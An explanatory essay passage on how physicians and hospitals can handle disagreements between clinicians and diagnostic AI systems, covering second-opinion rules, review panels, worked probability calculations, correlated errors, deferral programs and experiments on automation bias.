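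Some evidence suggests that agreement can raise confidence. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes how clinicians responded to different kinds of AI information while planning treatment. When they agreed with the information, it most often matched a plan or assessment they already had. One clinician learned that most others had also chosen not to give fluids and said this gave "a little reassurance". In many other cases, participants agreed with the information but denied that it had influenced them. A clinician with a wrong plan could have felt the same reassurance, though these remarks do not show that the added confidence was misplaced.

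A hospital could look for false confirmations by taking a random sample of cases in which the physician and the system agreed, and having a second physician diagnose them without seeing the earlier diagnoses. This would take less time than reviewing every agreement, but it would help patients outside the sample only once the hospital acted on the findings. Jongsma and Sand recommend making systems more interpretable and training physicians to watch for declining accuracy and poor input data. These measures could help whether or not the physician and the system agree.

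### How much reasoning colleagues exchange

In the title of his commentary on *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Benjamin Lang asks whether physicians who request a second opinion are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic". If they usually aren't, consulting a colleague differs less from consulting a system. A pathologist may send back a one-line report, and a physician who stops a colleague in a corridor may ask only whether a spot looks like cancer. A physician who accepts the answer because the colleague is usually right is relying on a track record, as they would with a system.

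Some clinicians already describe systems in similar terms. In the melanoma interviews, a general practitioner said that using AI was "just like having another person in the room". Others disagreed about whether it resembled a more expert colleague or a less expert one.

Kempt and Nagel could answer that a colleague can give reasons even if nobody usually asks for them. This ability matters most in a disagreement, which is when their rule applies. But that is a reason to require a conversation with the colleague, and their rule requires only a second opinion. A text message that said "looks normal to me" and gave no reasons would apparently satisfy it.

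### Making sense of a contradictory output

Kempt and colleagues ask when a disagreement with a system is meaningful. They distinguish meaningful disagreement from two kinds of error, using three cases in which a physician examines a patient for breast cancer with a system's help.

The physician copies the first patient's earlier cancer treatment incorrectly and plans care as if she had never had any, while the system correctly refers to the earlier treatment. For the second patient, who reports no problems, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting cancer at a very late stage. In both cases, the physician should adopt the result that is free of the error.

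For the third patient, the physician finds no cancer and the system reports an early stage of the disease. The physician still disagrees but can see how someone might interpret the evidence that way. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement. It requires the physician to understand enough about how the system produced its output to interpret that output as an assessment of the evidence. Otherwise, they suggest, the physician can no more disagree with the system than with a parrot repeating a sentence.

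These categories are easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time. A physician who sees a vessel inside the box does not yet know whether the box is a malfunction or a correct finding, and may need to ask a colleague or order another test. The requirement could also exclude some of the most useful outputs, since a system may detect patterns in an image that no physician can see. Kempt and colleagues reply that a physician who deliberately orders such an analysis should expect surprises, and that even a surprising output can then count as a meaningful disagreement. This makes the category much wider, because it can include outputs the physician cannot follow.

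They leave the final decision to the physician, who has a "prerogative to be wrong" but needs adequate reasons to reject a reasonable output. In their view, this burden comes from the physician's moral responsibility for the patient, not from any authority of the system. That answers part of the earlier worry about the burden of proof, because the physician only has to show that they considered the output and had grounds for a different diagnosis, not that the system was wrong.

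Kempt and colleagues also think that a physician deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis if a system agreed with it. This seems fair to the physician, who consulted every available source. But if hospitals followed this principle, a false confirmation would protect the physician from blame even though the patient still had the wrong diagnosis.

### Panels and soundboards

Kudina and de Boer (2021), in *Co-designing diagnosis*, propose involving more people in diagnosis because they think every diagnosis starts from someone's expectations. They cite an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules on CT scans into which researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla. The radiologists' training had taught them what to look for and where, and 83% did not notice the gorilla, although most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

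Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, Kudina and de Boer argue that people cannot interpret anything without such expectations, which can help as well as mislead. A system also has biases, which come from its data and design. They therefore want clinicians to compare the output with their own views and their colleagues', rather than treat the system or themselves as neutral.

Clinicians can learn from such comparisons. Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, whose work Kudina and de Boer discuss, found that a system used the skin around a lesion to identify pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage, while doctors tended to look only at the lesion. Medical trainees' accuracy for this condition rose from 32.5% to 47.3% after the researchers taught them to examine the surrounding skin. This result depended on the researchers working out what the system used, which a group of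 doctors may be unable to do from an ordinary output.

Kudina and de Boer's most concrete example of a panel comes from South Korean hospitals that began using machine-learning systems in cancer care in 2016. At least five doctors, both senior and junior, compared the system's options with their own and reached a joint decision. A large wall screen showed everyone the patient's data and the options. Junior doctors could question both the output and their seniors' ideas, which Kudina and de Boer say made the discussion less hierarchical.

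They take this example to suggest that such teams are possible and help doctors reach a correct diagnosis. To support the claim that they help, they also cite Tschandl and colleagues, who found that combining a system's probabilities with many doctors' judgements gave significantly more correct diagnoses than individual doctors or the system alone. That result supports pooling opinions, but it comes from research on skin lesions and does not show how much the discussions in South Korea improved diagnosis. The shared screen could also lead all five doctors towards the same option before anyone has spoken. Kempt and Nagel require a physician to commit to a diagnosis first. Applying that rule here, by having each doctor write down their own view beforehand, would reduce the risk.

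Kudina and de Boer also support "diagnostic soundboards in the form of peer panels", an idea they attribute to Grote and Berens. A soundboard is a colleague or small group to whom the clinician explains both the output and their own reasoning before deciding. A clinician can use one even when the output confirms the first diagnosis, because the colleague does not have to break a tie. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people are poor at judging their own arguments but good at finding faults in other people's. If they are right, a colleague who asks "Why are you sure it's a vessel?" could help without being a better radiologist than the clinician.

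Neither pair of authors turns the soundboard into a working procedure. The table shows how much each proposal specifies.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they see | What triggers review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempt and Nagel's rule | The physician in charge and another physician | The evidence about the patient; open whether the colleague sees the output | An output that contradicts the first diagnosis | The physician in charge |
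| The rule as Jongsma and Sand would extend it | The same | The same | Any output, whether it agrees or not | The physician in charge |
| The South Korean teams in Kudina and de Boer | At least five senior and junior doctors | The patient's data and the system's options on a shared screen | Open | The team jointly; open what happens if its members disagree |
| A soundboard or peer panel | Colleagues; number and specialties open | Open | Use of a machine-learning system; open whether this means every case | Open |

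These gaps matter because a panel's usefulness depends on which cases it reviews and how it decides. Having five doctors discuss every chest scan would take more of their time than a hospital can spare. If the physician chooses when to call a meeting, the panel will not see cases in which the physician is confident but wrong. A majority vote gives a clear answer but can overrule the one doctor who has noticed something the others missed, while requiring consensus can delay treatment.

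Kudina and de Boer also want patients to help interpret outputs. Systems use recorded, mostly quantified data, so a patient's own account can be overlooked. Patients may have to speak up about their history and circumstances, and not all of them can, so part of the doctor's job is to draw this information out and include it in the diagnosis. Such a conversation might have helped Kathryn, whose pets' prescriptions had raised her drug-risk score, more than a panel of physicians reviewing the score.

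### The pulmonary embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues test the existing approaches on the case of Dr Parker, whose patient has a small clot in one of the lung's small arteries (a pulmonary embolism) and a history of bleeding. Dr Parker would only monitor the patient, but a hypothetical system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. They assume that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. Up to 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, but it is uncertain whether clots in such small arteries always need treatment.

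If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER, the patient gets the full dose even though she has seen that the patient is stable and heard how much they fear bleeding. If she overrules it, its comparison with many similar patients contributes nothing to the decision. Neither approach leads naturally to the short course of anticoagulants she might choose after considering both her own observations and PE-TER's comparison.

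Under the rule of disagreement, Dr Parker would call a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues object that this could delay a treatment that works only if given promptly. The colleague might also recommend something else, such as thrombolysis, which dissolves clots, and Dr Parker would then have three recommendations to choose from. Even if the two physicians agreed, their disagreement with PE-TER would remain.

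The patient is stable and a telephone call may take only a few minutes, which weakens the objection about delay. A third recommendation could also be useful if it showed how uncertain the decision is. More importantly, Dr Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis, whereas Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for contradictory diagnoses. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment. The case therefore gives reason to doubt the extension but provides little evidence for or against the original rule.

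Pozzi and colleagues prefer to ask what a disagreement is about. It may be about the evidence, as when PE-TER uses mainly the scan and Dr Parker also observes the patient. It may be about how to weigh the evidence, if both consider the earlier bleeding but one treats it as more serious. Or it may be about values, as when PE-TER's recommendation and Dr Parker's plan are both cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding.

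These proposals list many possible responses, including gathering more evidence, repeating a test, changing a dose and referring the patient to another specialist, but do not match each response to a source of disagreement. Some matches are fairly clear. When the system lacks evidence, the physician should add it if possible, and may not need a colleague. When the disagreement is about how much weight to give the evidence, a specialist who has treated many similar patients could help a great deal. When it is about values, the physician should ask the patient, since no colleague can say whether this patient would rather risk bleeding or another clot.

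The same questions are useful for the chest scan. The system may not have received the six-year-old scan that shows the same spot, or it may give the spot's shape more weight than the physician does. The disagreement may also come from the threshold. If the physician thinks there is an 8% chance of a tumour and the software draws a box whenever its estimate is above 5%, their estimates may be the same.

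Opacity limits this approach, as Pozzi and colleagues partly recognise. The more kinds of data a system uses, the harder it is for the physician to know which of them affected the output. The physician may therefore have to respond to the disagreement without knowing what caused it.

### Whether hospitals need a protocol

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every type of disagreement would be undesirable, because the sources of disagreement vary too much and the physician and the system may both be partly right or both be wrong. They also think people should not always settle a disagreement quickly, because the disagreement can reveal real uncertainty and make clinicians more careful. In diagnosis, this could mean ordering another scan instead of deciding at once whether the physician or the system is right.

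Pozzi and colleagues' argument is convincing for medicine as a whole but weaker for a single clinic or test. In breast screening, everyone has the same examination for the same disease, and programmes can send disputed cases to another reader or a panel for arbitration. Without a protocol, each physician would also decide when to consult a colleague, and Pozzi and colleagues criticise rules on overruling outputs for allowing that kind of discretion.

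A protocol for disagreements could also give legal protection to physicians who follow it and give patients a standard by which to judge their care. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains that under English law, a physician who follows clinical guidelines usually has strong evidence of having acted reasonably. If a physician departs from an established protocol without explanation, a court may find a breach of the duty of care.

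Berz also argues that clinicians are not automatically negligent when they decline to defer to a statistically superior system, so a protocol would not have to make the system's output binding. Courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve information under its control, so hospitals have a reason to keep both the output and the physician's first diagnosis. They would also need these records to study how often each was right.

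A protocol can set out a procedure and leave the decision to the physician. For example, it could require a physician to record a diagnosis before seeing the output, and to speak to a named colleague if the two differ in a way that would change the patient's care. The deadline for that conversation could depend on the condition. It might be a few minutes for a stable patient with an embolism, or the next weekly meeting for a man with a spot on his lung. Dr Parker could follow such a protocol and still choose the short course.

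## What calculation shows about combining and reviewing judgements

The arguments for deference and for second opinions depend on assumptions about how often each party is right and whether they make mistakes on the same patients. Simple calculations with invented numbers show how much these assumptions affect whether a protocol for disagreements helps patients.

### Two judges and one question

Suppose a clinician and a system each judge whether a disease is present in 100 patients, half of whom have it. The system is correct for 90% of patients and the clinician for 80%, and these rates are the same for patients with and without the disease. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong. Both are then correct for 72 patients (0.9 × 0.8 × 100), only the system for 18, only the clinician for 8, and neither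 for 2.

The clinician and the system disagree about 26 of the 100 patients, and the system is right about 18 of those, or 69%. They agree about the other 74 and are right about 72, or 97%. A clinician with no further information should follow preemption and side with the system in every disagreement, and would then be right about 90 patients, the same number as the system alone. The clinician's verdict is still useful for sorting the patients into a large group whose diagnosis is nearly certain and a small group whose diagnosis is doubtful.

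A second clinician could settle the 26 disagreements. If this colleague is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will get about 21 of the 26 right, bringing the total correct to 93. To improve on following the system, the colleague has to be right in more than 69% of the disagreements. A colleague who always agreed with the first clinician would be right in only 8 of the 26, and the total would fall to 80.

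### A finding the system did not have

*Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines a finding's likelihood ratio as the probability of the finding in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. A positive output from a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a likelihood ratio of 9, the factor used in the earlier prevalence example. Other findings multiply the odds of disease by their own likelihood ratios. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) explains this application of Bayes' theorem for single test values as well as for positive and negative results.

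If a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, the odds are 1 to 9. A positive output from the system on the X-ray, with a likelihood ratio of 9, raises the odds to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. The physician then examines the patient and finds normal breathing and a clear chest. If these findings together are a fifth as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, their likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds fall to 0.2 to 1, a probability of about 17%.

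By the rough conventions in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio of 9 is a moderate increase in the likelihood of disease, and 0.2 is on the border between a small and a moderate decrease. Although the finding is weaker evidence than the output, and the physician may be a worse judge of X-rays than the system, the finding lowers the probability of disease from 50% to 17%. This is still above the original 10%, so the finding does not cancel the output.

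This multiplication is valid only if the finding and the output are independent both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. If the system had received the physician's notes, its output would already reflect the clear chest, and multiplying by 0.2 would count the same evidence twice. This is why Lange's rule depends on whether the system plausibly considered the user's reasons.

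Physicians can also misjudge how strong a finding is. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* compared the ratios implied by practitioners' estimates with the published evidence. For a positive urine culture, the median implied ratio was 9, which matched the evidence. For a positive exercise stress test, used to detect poor blood supply to the heart, the median was 21, but the evidence supports only 2.0 to 2.7. A ratio of 21 raises a 10% probability to 70%, while a ratio of 2.7 raises it to 23%.

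### The rule of disagreement in 1,000 patients

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second physician must give an opinion when the system contradicts the physician in charge. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that the physician in charge always adopts the second physician's conclusion. Suppose each physician has 80% sensitivity, the system has 85%, all three have 90% specificity, and all errors are independent.

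| | 100 ill patients | 900 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| First physician and system both right | 68 | 729 |
| Only the first physician right | 12 | 81 |
| Only the system right | 17 | 81 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 9 |
| Sent to the second physician | 29 | 162 |
| Second physician wrong | about 6 | about 16 |
| Wrong after review | about 9 | about 25 |

The second physician sees 191 patients, about one in five, but not the 12 on whom the first physician and the system make the same error. Missed cases fall from the first physician's 20 to about 9, and false alarms from 90 to about 25. The system alone would have missed 15 cases and raised 90 false alarms, so the rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than either the first physician or the system.

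Jongsma and Sand argue that agreements need review too, which would mean sending the other 809 patients to the colleague as well. With these numbers, the colleague would contradict the agreed diagnosis for about 97 patients and be right about only 10 or 11. Letting the colleague overrule the other two would do much more harm than good, and a majority vote would change nothing. Review of agreements could still help if a contradiction led to another test. It would be most efficient for the 77 patients whom both had called ill, since the colleague would object to about 22 of those diagnoses and be right about 8.

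### Correlated errors

Assuming independence is optimistic, particularly for a system that learned from radiologists' labels. Suppose the system still misses 15 ill patients, but 10 of them are among the 20 the first physician misses. Only 15 ill patients now reach the second physician, who misses 3 of them, so 13 patients go undiagnosed instead of 9. The first physician and the system are as accurate as before, and they agree on about 823 patients instead of 809, so a hospital that treated agreement as a sign of quality would wrongly think its care had improved.

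The choice of second physician matters just as much. If the system's errors are independent but the second physician repeats half of the first one's misses, the process again misses 13 patients. A review can correct an error only if at least one judgement of that patient is correct, and individual accuracy figures do not show how often this happens.

Two readers' errors can overlap even if neither copies the other. Suppose 20 of the 100 ill patients have faint tumours, which each reader misses 80% of the time, and the other 80 have obvious tumours, which each reader misses 5% of the time. Each reader misses 20 patients in total. Within each group their errors are independent, but they share about 13 misses (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.0025). If their errors were independent across all 100 patients, they would share 4.

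Software engineers encountered the same problem in a 1986 experiment, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes. Twenty-seven independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

A person's judgements may be less similar to a machine's than to another person's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and neural networks classify 4,800 images of everyday things such as bears and ovens, some with added noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a network's confidence in the possible labels, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Pairing a person with a network usually worked well, but not when the network was much less accurate.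 The figures do not carry over to scans, but they give some reason to prefer a good system to a second human reader with the same training.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) measures more directly how far the errors of models and radiologists overlap. It covers 729 breast cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists had called an earlier mammogram normal. A panel judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on the earlier mammogram and missed. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those the panel regarded as properly detected. If the models' errors were independent of the radiologists', the percentages would be about the same for both groups. The cancers that the radiologists missed were harder for the models too, but the models still found most of them. The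 sample had no known cancers that came to light between screening rounds, and the overlap may be larger for those.

### Adding up two sets of probabilities

A hospital could combine the clinician's and the algorithm's opinions by formula instead of sending disagreements to a colleague. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) use the term "peer model" for an arrangement in which clinician and algorithm address the same question. One version adds their probabilities for each diagnosis, then divides each sum by the total so that the results add up to 1. If a clinician gives pneumonia 0.6, a clot 0.3 and cancer 0.1, and the system gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the sums are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing by 2 gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the clot is the leading diagnosis.

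The peer model in effect averages the two judgements, so the result is never more confident than the more confident judge. If two judges start from even odds and each reaches 80% from independent evidence, their likelihood ratios of 4 multiply to 16 and the probability should be 94%, but the peer model leaves it at 80%. Averaging makes more sense when both judges have used the same evidence.

It can also do worse than either party. In the following example, the clinician and the system are both well calibrated. Of the 50 patients to whom the clinician gives an 80% chance of illness, 40 are ill, and of the 50 given 40%, 20 are ill. The same holds for the system.

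| Patients | Clinician's probability | System's probability | Average | Number actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20 |

If patients with an estimated probability above 50% are counted as ill, the clinician and the system each classify 70 patients correctly, but the average of their estimates classifies only 60 correctly. Following whichever of the two is more confident also gives 60. The clinician's estimate of 80% is accurate overall but badly wrong for the patients to whom the system gives 40%.

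Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed formula avoids this problem. Any rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, and is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party, must in effect always follow the same party, except that it may follow another party who is completely certain. The theorem concerns guarantees, so averaging can still work well in many settings, and researchers have had good results from pooling human and machine diagnoses of written cases. To get a guarantee, a hospital needs either independent errors or data on how often patients are ill at each combination of the two parties' probabilities. With the data in the table, it could call patients ill only when both parties give a probability of 80%, and be right about 80 patients.

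Grote and Keeling imagine a clinician who judges pain from knee X-rays with 70% accuracy for Black patients and 90% for white patients, and an algorithm with the reverse figures. They expect averaging the two pain scores to give 80% accuracy for both groups, but the accuracy of the averaged scores could be higher or lower. They expect about 90% for both groups if the clinician instead defers to the algorithm when the clinician is unsure and the algorithm is confident. This requires the clinician and the algorithm each to be less confident about the patients they judge less accurately, and a clinician with an unrecognised bias may not be.

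They also describe an "auditing model", in which software flags a case only if the clinician's diagnosis is not on the algorithm's list of plausible ones. This would settle what counts as a contradiction when a system gives a ranked list, which Kempt and Nagel leave open. The length of the list would then determine how many cases a colleague has to see.

### Systems that learn when to hand over a case

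Some developers have used joint data to train a program that decides who should make the diagnosis. The best-known example in medicine is Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC), which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research. CoDoC leaves the existing diagnostic system unchanged and adds a small program that receives only that system's score (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*).

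CoDoC learns from past cases, each consisting of the system's score, the clinicians' verdict and the result of a reference standard such as a biopsy. For each score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the system did better. Few cases have exactly the same score, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. If the estimate favours the clinicians, CoDoC hands the case to them and they read it without the system's help. Otherwise, it accepts the system's verdict.

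Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in a UK screening programme, where two people read each image and a third opinion may settle the result. In one configuration, CoDoC would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, while matching the programme's cancer detection rate. Human readings would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and the researchers showed that a rule based on the score alone could hardly improve them, even if it was trained on the test cases. Handing cases to a clinician helps only when the clinician judges some identifiable group of cases better than the system does.

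These were simulations using historical readings. The radiologists did not know that a machine had selected certain cases for them, and they might read differently if they did. Also, unlike with the rule of disagreement, nobody reads the cases that CoDoC keeps, so a physician who knew of an old scan showing the same spot would have no chance to mention it.

Newer designs help clinicians with the cases they receive. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model by Strong and colleagues that passes on uncertain cases with a short summary of the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let a program choose whether the verdict comes from the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without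 AI.

The AI alone was right in 92.0% of judgements, radiologists alone in 91.9%, and radiologists with AI in 92.3%. A program that could choose only between the AI alone and radiologists alone did no better than the AI alone. With all three options, the best version reached 97.5% and sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. It did equally well when its only input was the name of the abnormality, so much of the benefit might come from a simple list matching each abnormality to one of the three options. But the dataset was small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, so the list might not suit any particular radiologist.

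### What a hospital would have to measure

Most of these calculations need figures that hospitals do not routinely collect.

| Quantity | What it determines |
|---|---|
| How common the disease is among the patients tested | What a positive or negative output means |
| Sensitivity and specificity of clinicians before they see the output, and of the system, on the same patients | Who is usually right in a disagreement |
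| How often both are wrong, counted separately for ill and healthy patients | How many errors a review of disagreements can never reach |
| The second physician's accuracy on the disputed cases | Whether the review improves on following the system |
| Likelihood ratios of findings the system lacks, among patients with the same output | When a finding justifies overruling the system |

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for the second and third rows. Clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the output, a fixed version of the model processes the same information, and the hospital compares both with a reference standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases,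 about half the 1.5% in the example.

They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the figure expected from independence. Few hospitals could apply this test, because even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would show it convincingly only 3% of the time, and one of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. But a hospital may not need to show independence. It could put the measured overlap into a table like the one for 1,000 patients and decide whether the number of errors left after review is acceptable.

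The number of shared misses is the hardest figure to obtain, because patients whom both the physician and the system call healthy rarely have a biopsy. In the 1,000-patient example with independent errors, there are 732 such patients, and 3 of them are ill. If the hospital followed up a random 100 of the 732, it would find none of the 3 about two times in three. If the system also missed half of the ill patients the physician missed, 10 of 739 such patients would be ill, and a random 100 would still include none of them about a quarter of the time. Finding no ill patients in a sample of 100 is therefore only weak evidence that the errors are independent.

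## Experiments on how clinicians use right and wrong advice

Clinicians may abandon a correct diagnosis because the system suggests a wrong one, or keep a wrong diagnosis even though the system suggests the correct one. Researchers who look only at average accuracy can miss both mistakes. If, after seeing the system's outputs, physicians change 15 of 100 diagnoses from wrong to right and another 15 from right to wrong, their accuracy stays the same, and researchers may conclude that they ignored the system. To tell the two mistakes apart, researchers need to know whether each output was right and what the clinician would have concluded without it.

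### Early experiments with images

*Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies that compared clinicians with and without machine-learning support. All of the systems analysed medical images. Of 107 results that researchers had tested for statistical significance, 54 showed an improvement with support, 4 showed a decline and 49 showed no clear change. The typical study had only four clinicians, and 44% of its cases had the disease. In the six studies that came closest to ordinary practice, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. Vasey and colleagues found no robust evidence that the systems made clinicians better at diagnosis.

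In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and co-authors reported that good AI support improved clinicians' diagnoses of skin lesions, with the least experienced gaining most, but that faulty support misled clinicians at every level of experience. Susanne Gaube and co-authors (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with written advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, although human experts had produced all of it. Radiologists rated the advice lower when the label said AI, but wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried.

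The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and co-authors measured the effect in mammogram reading. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

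| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong about more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The table compares accuracy with right advice to accuracy with wrong advice, so each drop combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. It does not show how far the radiologists' accuracy fell below its unaided level.

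### Undervaluing a prediction and counting it twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine a machine-learning system's prediction with their own reading. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the system's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

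The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the system's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the system never received, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the system lacked, but they did not combine it well with the system's predictions.

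The average included both gains and losses. Predictions helped when the system was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the system was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a disease less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists give the prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treat the two as independent even though both come largely from the same X-ray.

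Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the system gives one man a 50% chance of having it. Taken alone, this output multiplies his odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. The radiologist has already noticed the shadow that the system used and also estimates 50%. If the system used nothing else, its output adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the output as new evidence multiplies the odds by 9 again and reaches 90%. A radiologist who makes the same mistake but gives the output half the weight that new evidence would deserve multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and still reaches 75%.

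Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone would never make the predictions harmful, because radiologists would still gain something from them. The harm comes from treating dependent evidence as independent, so telling radiologists to trust the system more could make some of their estimates worse. Given the mistakes radiologists actually made, most patients would do best if either the radiologist or the system made the diagnosis alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the prediction would make sense much more often.

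### Differences between radiologists

A hospital might want to give the system only to the radiologists who benefit from it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to identify them, using data on 140 radiologists from the same project. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability estimate and the reference standard on a scale of 0 to 100. Unaided, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With the system, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase.

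Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Unaided skill did not predict it either when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate sets of patients. Using the same patients for both made weaker radiologists falsely appear to gain more, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on the next reading with or without help.

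The accuracy of the prediction mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the system was within 20 points of the reference standard and rose by 17 points when the system was wrong by more than 80 points. Such large errors were rare, with 371 readings in that group compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate one. For errors of the same size, predictions that were too high generally did more harm than those that were too low.

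This is consistent with Dratsch's finding that experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch measured performance when the suggestion was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all predictions, right and wrong. An experienced radiologist could resist more bad advice but also make less use of good advice.

### Access to a language model

In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Ethan Goh and co-authors tested whether a language model improves physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources, either alone or with the model. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders gave points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the model had a median score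 of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

This apparent large loss could have occurred because physicians rejected good suggestions or because their questions failed to elicit them. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. A physician who types only "causes of fatigue?" may never see the answer the model would have given to the full case.

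Later trials found more benefit from giving physicians access to a model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management than those without it in a 2025 trial by Goh and co-authors, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and co-authors, physicians improved whether they saw the model's opinion before or after making their own assessment. Physicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

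### Deliberate errors

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, researchers inserted errors into a model's suggestions, which Goh's trial had left unaltered, to see whether physicians would notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received suggestions without inserted errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

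Physicians' reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18 points. If the flawed suggestions affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the trial gives strong evidence that wrong suggestions led to worse diagnoses than right ones. Like Dratsch's experiment, it had no group without suggestions, so physicians with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or may only have missed the benefit of good advice in three cases.

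### Errors clinicians would have made anyway

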